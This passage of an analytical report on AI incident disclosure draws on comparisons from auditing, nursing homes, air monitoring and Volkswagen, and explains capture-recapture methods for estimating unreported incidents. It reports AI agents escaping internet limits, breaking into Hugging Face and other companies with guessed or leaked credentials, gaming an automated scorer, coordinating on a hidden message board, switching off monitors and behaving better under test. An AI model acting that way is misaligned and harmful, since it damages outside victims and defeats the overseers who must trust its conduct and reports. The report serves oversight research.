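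To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary chance variation. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

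LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. LMArena calculates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model. The 11-point figure fits the formula above if the additional votes cut the standard error to about five points. LMArena also objects, fairly, to a simulation in the paper that suggested gains of about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the versions varied. The paper's text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so neither figure is a good guide to the real site.

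Some of the gain from testing many versions is real, because developers learn which version people prefer and release it. LMArena says this is what a good benchmark is for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. They also had an interest of their own, since Cohere competes with the companies they criticised.

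The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's early replies on social media didn't address the unpublished scores. The public could have learned something from those scores about how reliably each company makes good models. If one developer succeeds with its first version and another with its 27th, the leaderboard shows the same result for both. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. This would correct for lucky scores but leave the discarded ones unpublished.

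A safety score in a system card could mislead in the same way if the developer tested many versions and used that score to choose between them. New votes eventually correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena, but a lucky safety score stays uncorrected if nobody repeats the test.

### Successive accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and four more substantial public accounts followed over the next five weeks.

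| Date in 2026 | Account | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI's models had found an unknown software flaw, escaped limits on their internet access and broken into Hugging Face. |
| July 29 | Hugging Face's report | Lines of code and other evidence from the victim's own systems |
| August 5 | Talk by OpenAI staff at Black Hat, a security conference | The agents' message board, examples of their messages, and the fact that the activity leading up to the attack began in May |
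| August 26 | OpenAI's 37-page report | A timeline from before the attack to the days after it, including warning signs that OpenAI had missed |
| August 26 | 91-page report by METR and Redwood Research | How the agents worked together, and why they attacked |

The explanation of the agents' motive changed over time. An early article by Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, described a model that broke into another company's systems to get the answers to its test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task, so they had no need to steal any. Someone who stopped following the story in July would have missed that most of the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer.

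It is hard to blame OpenAI for leaving this out on July 21, since it had found evidence of its agents' role only a day earlier. Its delay in disclosing the message board is harder to excuse, because its responders had traced an alert to the board in June, but the company first described it publicly in August.

At Black Hat, OpenAI's staff showed real messages between agents, but the company's later written report gave only a hypothetical example. Unlike Hugging Face's report, it contained no code. It also left out the instructions researchers had given the agents. OpenAI did not reply when Forlini asked about this. Without the instructions, outsiders can't judge how far they encouraged the agents to win by any means.

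OpenAI asked two outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period covers the attack but not the June alert that preceded it or OpenAI's later discovery of its own role. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own report to judge whether the company should have stopped the attack sooner. In it, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The one-week window was sensible for so short an investigation, but a reader who knows only that independent investigators examined the incident could easily assume that they also checked the company's conduct before and after it.

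### Delayed disclosure

The OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to report it, so most of the delay probably came before the discovery, and better monitoring could have shortened that part. OpenAI chose to wait the final month, which is twice as long as California allows for the incidents its law covers.

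Another case that summer involved four developers and one supplier, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests how well AI models can hack. In May it was running models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a test environment full of fictional companies. The environment should have had no internet access, but someone had left the connection on, and some of the models broke into real companies.

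Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July. Anthropic disclosed them publicly at the end of that month, and OpenAI and Meta had also confirmed incidents by August 7. Google confirmed its involvement on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the public had heard for months about seemingly separate breakouts that a single fault at one supplier had caused.

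Irregular could have revealed the connection to Google much earlier. On August 7, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked whether the three known developers were the only ones affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether this meant faults in the test environment or undisclosed incidents. Irregular had already told Google by then. The statement may have been true of the faults, but it could easily have reassured readers about undisclosed incidents.

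Gemini used fairly simple methods in the three break-ins. In one, Irregular had asked the model to get information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and the model guessed a password for the real company's service. In the other two, it found login details in public online repositories and used them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, and that Google notified the authorities and made sure the companies knew.

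The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure. Its reason was that they had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. That standard is defensible, but each developer applied its own. Anyone who ranked the companies' models in August by counting announcements would have judged Google's the best behaved, because Google had set a higher bar for telling the public.

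The staggered announcements could also make readers count too many failures. Four companies each losing control of a model in a different way would suggest a widespread problem with containment, whereas Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment is mainly a problem of managing suppliers. Constantin is right about how the models reached the internet, but the misconfiguration explains less about what they did there, because an open connection does not by itself make a model guess a real company's password.

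### Reasons for holding back

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Details of an attack can help the next attacker, which is why Anthropic left the agencies' names out of its October report. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and Cruise removed confidential business information from the engineering study it published alongside the law firm's report. An early account may also be wrong, and Irregular could give that reason for its silence while it was still investigating.

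These reasons mostly justify withholding details or delaying disclosure, and rarely justify concealing that an incident happened. Irregular could have said in August that other developers were affected without naming them or describing the fault. A developer can also confidentially give a regulator details that it would not publish. NHTSA's rules allow for unfinished inquiries by requiring a first report within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days. Cruise's failure to correct its second report shows that such a system works only if somebody checks whether the first account is still true.

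Customers don't seem to force companies to disclose more. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, all of which anyone can download and run. Coverage of safety and similar topics depended mainly on which company had written the document. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. The study counted keywords, so it measured whether a document mentions a subject more than how well it covers it. Still, if users strongly rewarded openness, popular models should have had noticeably fuller documents.

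### Whether reporting duties discourage searching

Requiring disclosure is the obvious remedy if voluntary disclosure is patchy. The main objection is that harsh rules could leave everyone knowing less. Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz in an interview that the worst outcome would be companies hiding problems because they fear a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. A company can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for problems. California's reporting deadline, for example, runs from discovery, so it never starts for a problem that nobody finds.

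An example with invented figures shows when a developer would prefer not to look for problems in its model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden problem, and a search that would certainly find it costs $1 million. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders have a 30% chance of exposing any problem, and exposure would cost the developer $50 million. Not searching therefore costs $3 million on average (0.20 × 0.30 × $50 million). Searching costs $1 million plus 20% of what reporting a problem would cost the developer. A developer that cares only about money will therefore search if reporting a problem would cost it less than $10 million, and otherwise will prefer not to search.

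A government that wants companies to search harder for problems could make reporting less costly, for example by promising leniency to those that come forward. It could also raise the chance that outsiders find problems independently. If that chance rose from 30% to 60%, the developer would search as long as reporting cost it less than $25 million. Independent checks therefore let a government be stricter without discouraging companies from searching. The example understates the case for searching because it ignores the benefit of fixing a problem before it does harm.

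Chris Parker, another professor at the same university, compares the problem to product recalls, where companies often discover defects that customers and regulators cannot see. He thinks the rules should give companies a reason to disclose and fix defects, with credible consequences for those that don't. In practice this means punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Cruise's fines fit that pattern, since they were for incomplete reports and not for the crash. The suspension of its permit is a less clear example, because California acted partly on Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging and partly on the dragging itself, which suggested that the cars were unsafe. Cruise might have lost the permit even if it had disclosed everything, so a company in the same position could reasonably fear telling the truth.

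Laseter and Parker give expert opinions, and neither offers data on how often reporting rules have stopped companies from looking. The events of 2026 don't settle the question either. Anthropic kept searching its old transcripts after its first finds had brought it a lot of bad publicity, but few binding rules applied at the time.

The drug trials suggest another way to keep companies looking for problems, which is to make testing a condition of sale. Honest publication of negative trials became more common after the reporting rules tightened, and companies kept running trials because they could not get a drug approved without them. American law sets no comparable condition for selling an AI model, so a developer can still decide not to search for problems it fears finding.

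## How far self-reports and paid inspectors erred in other industries

No independent list of AI incidents exists to check developers' reports against. In four other industries, researchers could work out how wrong the official measurement was by comparing it with a second one. Factory auditors in India often filed false reports, as did nursing homes in the United States. American air monitors gave accurate readings, but on days when the air was slightly cleaner than usual. Volkswagen's diesel cars were clean in the official laboratory test, but only because their software detected it.

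These industries are not a fair sample, because researchers tend to look where they already suspect a problem, and a study that found honest reporting would attract less attention. The cases show how large an error can get and sometimes what reduced it, but an overseer can't use them to estimate what share of AI incidents goes unreported.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up yearly environmental audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper, limiting a firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who file false reports.

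Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the system with a two-year experiment. Regulators, auditors and factories had all told them beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while taking and analysing those samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

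The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
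| Payment | The plant pays whatever it agrees with the auditor | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeats |

Each repeat is a back-check, a second, independent measurement of something already reported. Half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors that this might happen, and the results did not affect anyone's pay.

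Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but the back-checks did not, so the cluster can't be explained by factories spending only as much on cleaning as the law requires. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who skips the sampling has to make up a number, and one slightly below the limit is a safe choice for any plant. As a result, the regulator couldn't tell which plants were the cleanest or the dirtiest.

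Duflo and colleagues compared audits with back-checks for eight pollutants. Under the old system, about 84% of audit readings were within the limit, but only 56% of back-check readings were. The regulator heard about a third as many violations as the back-checks found.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with back-checks, they also found an improvement, but with less certainty.

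Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was far more likely to punish the worst violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where they were less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

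The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that these extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and the changes also depend on each other. A factory can still bribe an auditor who earns a fixed fee if nobody checks the readings, and auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories choose them, even with back-checks.

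The bonus started a year after the other changes, and reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but anything else that changed at those plants then could have contributed. An overseer who adopted only the back-checks would have no experimental evidence that they work alone.

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because Gujarat had dozens of similar auditing firms, while few organisations can examine an advanced AI model. Back-checks could be easier for AI than for pollution. The wastewater an auditor had measured was gone by the time a back-checker reached the factory, but an outsider can reread the same transcript that a developer's staff judged, provided the developer hands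 over an unaltered copy.

### Falls in American nursing homes

The US government runs a website that helps families choose a nursing home. It publishes the share of each home's long-stay residents who have had a fall causing a major injury, such as a broken bone. The government calculates this from forms that the homes fill in themselves, so a home that leaves out falls looks safer.

*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) compared nursing homes' own reports of falls with hospitals' bills to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals have their own reason to record injuries, because they bill for treating them. The bills from January 2011 to September 2015 included 150,828 falls with major injury among nursing-home residents, of which the homes had reported 57.5%.

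The homes almost certainly knew about these falls, because Sanghavi and colleagues counted only residents whom the home had recorded as leaving for hospital and who returned to the same home within a day of discharge.

Homes were much better at reporting falls that were not their responsibility, recording 94% of the serious falls residents had suffered in the month before moving in. The difference suggests that homes underreported their own falls more from reluctance than from carelessness, though the researchers note that admission paperwork might work better than discharge paperwork.

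The published figures imply that homes recorded a fall of some kind in about 77% of the cases, and that in roughly one case in five they recorded the fall but not a major injury. Staff may not have known how bad the injury was when the resident left, but they had time to correct the form after the resident came back.

Families could still have used the published rates to compare homes if every home had reported the same 57.5% of its falls, but those rates correlated only weakly with the rates from hospital bills. The correlation was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, so variation in one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Even honest reporting would not have produced a perfect correlation, because the published rates leave out short-stay residents and include injuries that didn't need a hospital stay.

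*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a 2025 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that the problem had persisted in a similar comparison for the year to June 2023. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 such falls. Those with the lowest published fall rates had left out almost two-thirds of their falls, compared with about a third at homes with the highest rates. One large home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top rating of five stars.

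The link between low published rates and bad reporting is partly arithmetic, since leaving out falls lowers a home's rate. But a family reading the website can't tell a safe home from one that doesn't report.

Hospital bills cover only Medicare patients whose falls put them in hospital, so researchers can't use them to check how well homes report lesser injuries. Neither study established why homes left falls out.

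The method works because a serious fall leaves a record at a second organisation with different motives. Some AI incidents also leave an outside record, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But the police did not know that an AI model had written the tip, whereas a hospital knows that its patient fell. When an agent switches off its own monitor, the only record may be inside the company, which leaves outsiders nothing to compare with the company's report.

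### Air monitors that ran every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air. A county that exceeds them faces costly restrictions on its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Monitoring every day costs about twice as much as monitoring every sixth day, so the EPA has let many sites monitor only every sixth day, on dates it publishes in advance.

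Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to measure pollution on the five days in every six when the monitors were off. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured particles in the air by how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013 and found the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days.

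This is strong evidence that people responded to the schedule, because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around sites that ran every day, where nobody had a reason to respond. After sites closed, the gap there disappeared because the air got worse on what would have been monitoring days.

A 1.6% gap makes a county's recorded average only about 1.3% too low, which would rarely matter. But the gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit. Suppose a county's true average is 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre, when the limit that applied at the time was 15. If a 7% gap lasted all year, and ground-level pollution followed the satellite's readings, the monitor would record about 14.6 and the county would pass.

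This gap could arise without anyone falsifying anything. Local governments were about 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can't explain much of the gap. The satellite data don't show who else cut their pollution on those days.

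The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found that air at sites monitored every third day was about 9% dirtier on average when the monitors were off. Zou had found no significant gap at such sites, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The inspector general found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site. It recommended that the EPA stop publishing the schedule and regularly check the monitors against other measurements, and the EPA agreed.

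Air-quality monitors that should run daily sometimes stop, and an official who expects bad air might have a reason to switch one off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a way to test for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by comparing when monitors shut down with when local governments expected bad air. An overseer with access to a developer's logs could similarly check whether monitoring tends to lapse during the riskiest work.

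Another remedy is to penalise missing data. In an interview with Resources, Zou described a rule in an American programme that limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. If a plant is missing too many readings, the EPA fills each gap with the highest recent value, so the plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor when emissions are high.

An AI developer that knew the date of an inspection in advance could similarly supervise its systems more carefully during it. Partial monitoring can also mislead when nobody is trying to avoid it, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's reasoning monitors before the Hugging Face attack. Overseers of AI have an advantage over air regulators because computers can record every run. An inspector can therefore choose which days to examine after they have passed, when it is too late for anyone to behave differently.

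### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to judge a new car's exhaust almost entirely by a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

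On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, and another emitted five to 20 times. Both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet the standard in ordinary driving.

The engineers tested only three cars, so they could show a large gap but not its cause. Hills and hard acceleration raise emissions, and a faulty part could have done so too. Regulators pressed Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted, in September 2015, that it had installed software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

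A regulator could have watched every laboratory test and recorded every result correctly without finding anything wrong. Back-checks like Gujarat's would also have failed if they had repeated the same test. The second measurement had to take place in conditions that the car's software would not detect as a test.

AI models can also behave better when they recognise a test, as researchers suspected in the 2025 experiments on covert actions. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote their software to do this, but a model could learn to do it in training without anyone at the company intending or knowing it. An honest developer might then publish accurate test results that mislead everyone, including the developer. Penalties for cheating might have deterred Volkswagen, but they would do little to prevent this kind of error.

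The closest equivalent of a road test for an AI model is a review of how it behaves in ordinary use. Differences between test and ordinary behaviour are harder to interpret than Volkswagen's lab and road results, because the tasks differ as well as the setting. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and 3% of real jobs, the real jobs may offer more opportunities to misbehave. A fairer comparison would give the model the same tasks twice, once with signs that it is being tested and once without, though removing every sign is hard.

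### Misbehaviour has no agreed unit

The researchers in all four cases could compare two records because both described much the same thing, such as milligrams of soot or a broken hip. Misbehaviour by AI agents has no standard unit. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and one company might report such an attack as a single incident while another reports it as 700. If an overseer compared the two companies' totals, the difference would mostly reflect how each company counts incidents.

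Judgements of severity also vary between honest people. Suppose a developer's staff rate five of 100 transcripts as serious, and an outside reader rates 12 of the same transcripts as serious. In Gujarat, a difference that large and one-sided would be good evidence of false reporting, but here it might only mean that the outsider is stricter. The overseer could ask several other outsiders to read the same transcripts without seeing the earlier verdicts. If they mostly find 11 to 13 serious cases, the staff look lenient. If their counts range from four to 15, the definition of "serious" is too vague for the comparison to show much about the staff.

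Some facts about AI incidents, such as how many forms an agent submitted or whether it used a stolen password, are as easy to check as a broken hip. A second record can show that a report of these facts is wrong, much as a hospital bill can, but it can't show that a verdict such as "minimal real-world impact" is wrong.

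## Comparing two records to estimate what is missing

An overseer can also use a second record to check how much a developer's files leave out. The overseer takes events from the second record, looks for each one in the developer's files, and treats the share found as an estimate of how complete the files are. METR ran this test at OpenAI in August 2026 while investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The first results were so poor that OpenAI then supplied a set of transcripts more than four times as large.

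### METR's test of OpenAI's transcripts

On METR's first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. Such a search finds the obvious attackers but doesn't show how many others it missed. On August 3, METR proposed a broader set of data. It also offered to continue with the existing transcripts if its report could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose this option because collecting the rest would take much longer.

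On its second visit, METR compared the transcripts with the agents' message board. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and had analysis agents search the transcripts for the author of each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the search traced three of those to their authors. OpenAI later searched more carefully for the same 15 and traced six. In a larger test, OpenAI drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, this suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

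OpenAI then invited METR back and this time selected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, bringing METR's total to about 1,300. METR drew another 100 random messages, and its analysis agents traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent.

| Test | Transcripts | Messages traced | Share | 95% confidence interval |
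|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first search | 285 | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI's search for the same messages | 285 | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| OpenAI's larger test | 285 | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final test, traced to an exact action | 1,300 | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Final test, traced at least to an agent | 1,300 | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to 100% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true share in 95% of repeated samples. METR's three out of 15 could have come from a set holding anywhere from 4% to nearly half of the activity. The result was still useful because a nearly complete set would hardly ever produce it if the search worked reasonably well.

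The intervals account for chance in which messages were sampled, but not for mistakes in the search. OpenAI found twice as many authors as METR among the same 15 messages, so METR's first search had missed at least half of the authors it could have found. The share traced equals the completeness of the set multiplied by the success rate of the search. For example, if a search finds five of every six authors in the set, a set that is 30% complete will look 25% complete.

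METR concluded that agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The sample result of 99 out of 100 is consistent with that, although the true share could also be slightly under 95%. METR's lower figure for the agents' activity, a little over 90%, allows for gaps in the agents' transcripts.

After its second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. Once it had nearly all the transcripts, it could see who had written and read each message and work out the order of events in the agents' large joint projects. It also discovered the falsified entries. Working from the smaller set, METR had mistaken "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, for a stage of some project. It was actually an agent's name, and the agent that usually went by it had coordinated much of the work, sending about a tenth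 of all assignments on the board while it was active.

### What the test took on trust

OpenAI selected the final transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, and METR tested them with messages from the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the messages. The result of 99 out of 100 is therefore good evidence that METR had nearly all the board's users, but weaker evidence that it had nearly all the attackers. METR's searches suggested that agents did little of their communicating outside the board, but those searches covered only the transcripts it had.

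The test also assumed that the copy of the board, which OpenAI made on July 20, was complete. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran the board, so they could have deleted or edited messages, and METR had no transcripts from those later days. METR thought this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and every earlier attempt it saw had failed. But the test could not detect a deletion, because a deleted message could not appear in a random sample.

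Finally, the tracing was done by analysis agents, which METR told to search exhaustively and to try creative methods if they failed at first. These instructions reduce the number of missed authors but may also encourage false matches, which would make the transcripts look more complete than they were. An overseer could guard against this by having a person check a random sample of the matches, a fairly small job when each match points to one action in one transcript.

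### Estimating incidents that neither source found

With two incomplete records, an overseer can also estimate how many incidents appear in neither, using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases are missing from disease registers.

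Suppose a developer logs 60 incidents in a year and an outside source finds 40, with 20 incidents appearing in both records. Together, the records contain 80 different incidents. The developer logged half of the incidents the outside source found. If it also logged half of the incidents the outside source missed, its 60 are half of the total. The total is then about 120, and about 40 incidents are in neither record.

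In general, if the two records contain n₁ and n₂ incidents and m of these are in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

This formula tends to give slightly too high an answer when the numbers are small. Chapman's correction reduces the error:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 21 − 1 ≈ 118

The 95% confidence interval for this example runs from about 99 to 165. The upper end is further from the estimate because the number of shared incidents is the divisor, so a few fewer matches would raise the estimate more than a few extra would lower it.

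Ten reports from a developer could mean 12 incidents or 100. Capture-recapture helps distinguish these cases because the overlap between the two records gives an estimate of the developer's reporting rate.

The method requires both sources to cover the same period and the same kind of incident. Investigators also have to recognise when two entries describe the same incident. If they missed five of the 20 matches, the estimate would rise from 120 to 160. Missed matches are a serious risk with AI incidents, because a victim may record a strange form or a failed login without knowing that an AI agent caused it.

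### When the two sources are not independent

The calculation also assumes that an incident's presence in one record doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. In practice, both sources often find the same conspicuous incidents. Suppose there are 50 conspicuous incidents and 200 obscure ones. The developer logs 80% of the conspicuous incidents and 10% of the obscure ones, while the outside source finds 60% and 5%. The developer then has 60 incidents, the outside source has 40, and about 25 are in both records. The formula gives an estimated total of 96, when the true number is 250.

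Sources can also avoid each other's cases. Journalists, for example, may prefer to publish incidents that a company has not disclosed. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

| Relationship between the sources | Developer | Outside source | In both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Both find the conspicuous incidents | 60 | 40 | 25 | 96 | 250 |
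| Outside source prefers what the developer left out | 60 | 40 | 10 | 240 | 120 |

An overseer sees only the middle three columns of numbers and the estimate calculated from them, so it cannot tell from the data which row describes its situation.

Public health researchers have faced this problem for decades. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, explains that when the police and the labour inspectorate hear of a death, the doctor who examines the body probably also hears that it was work-related and writes this on the death certificate. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors whose diagnoses go into the national hospital database are often the ones who notify the disease registers. In both countries the records overlap more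 than independent ones would, so the estimate is too low.

One remedy is to merge sources that depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* found that two sets of official death records were highly interdependent, so it combined them into one "official" source and compared that with church records.

Another option is to add a third source, which makes it possible to test whether the first two are independent. Suppose the third source has 30 incidents, of which the developer logged 15 and the outside source found 10. If those two were independent, about five of the 30 would appear in both. Finding nine would suggest that they tend to record the same incidents. The French review recommends at least three sources for this reason, but it found only one study that had used three. Even three sources can't reveal a type of incident that all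 of them miss.

With AI incidents, the two records will usually depend on each other in a way that makes the estimate of what is missing too low. The Philadelphia police recognised that the tip was false only after Anthropic told them about it. An overseer who counted the police as an independent source would find a perfect match between the two records and conclude that Anthropic had missed nothing. To avoid this error, the overseer would have to ask what the police knew before Anthropic contacted them.

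### How complete are the AI incident databases?

Public databases of AI incidents could serve as a second source. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports, and the OECD's monitor, which uses AI models to pick incidents out of the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. It also describes the filters an incident has to pass to be included. Someone has to detect the incident, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up by a database and judged to fit that database's definition of an incident.

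Both databases rely mainly on news articles, so they probably miss the same incidents. A shocking answer from an American chatbot has a good chance of appearing in both, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English may appear in neither. Comparing the two databases would therefore make them look more complete than they are. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases' counts as lower bounds.

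The databases may be especially likely to miss incidents involving AI agents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news stories tend to cover emotive cases and measurable harm, so they probably miss many technical incidents in which a model schemed against its users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the databases contain only what someone has made public or volunteered, mostly without much detail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the press reports more incidents when AI is attracting attention and fewer as the technology becomes routine.

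Entries in the databases also don't correspond one-to-one with incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some described many cases at once. The OECD's monitor can also count one incident twice, because it groups articles within a four-day window and a story may return to the news a month later.

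*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges these two databases with a third into a set of 9,001 incidents. It keeps two records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident. This suits a catalogue, because a wrong merger would erase an incident, but the missed matches would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

They then compared the incidents with the reports that companies must file with America's financial regulator, the SEC, which was possible for 1,901 incidents. For half of these, the company's filings did not mention that kind of AI risk either before or after the incident. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Disclosure was highly selective. The filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to elections.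 These gaps don't measure concealment, because companies have to disclose only what would matter to investors.

Aviation has much older reporting rules than AI, and its published record still has large gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a count of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, of which 57% had a published final report. This share could be calculated because an industry task force kept a list of accidents separate from the investigators' reports. The paper also suggests using the overlap between different countries' records to estimate what each one misses. Because two countries can agree on which aircraft crashed, aviation authorities are better placed to do this than AI regulators.

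### How many cases to check

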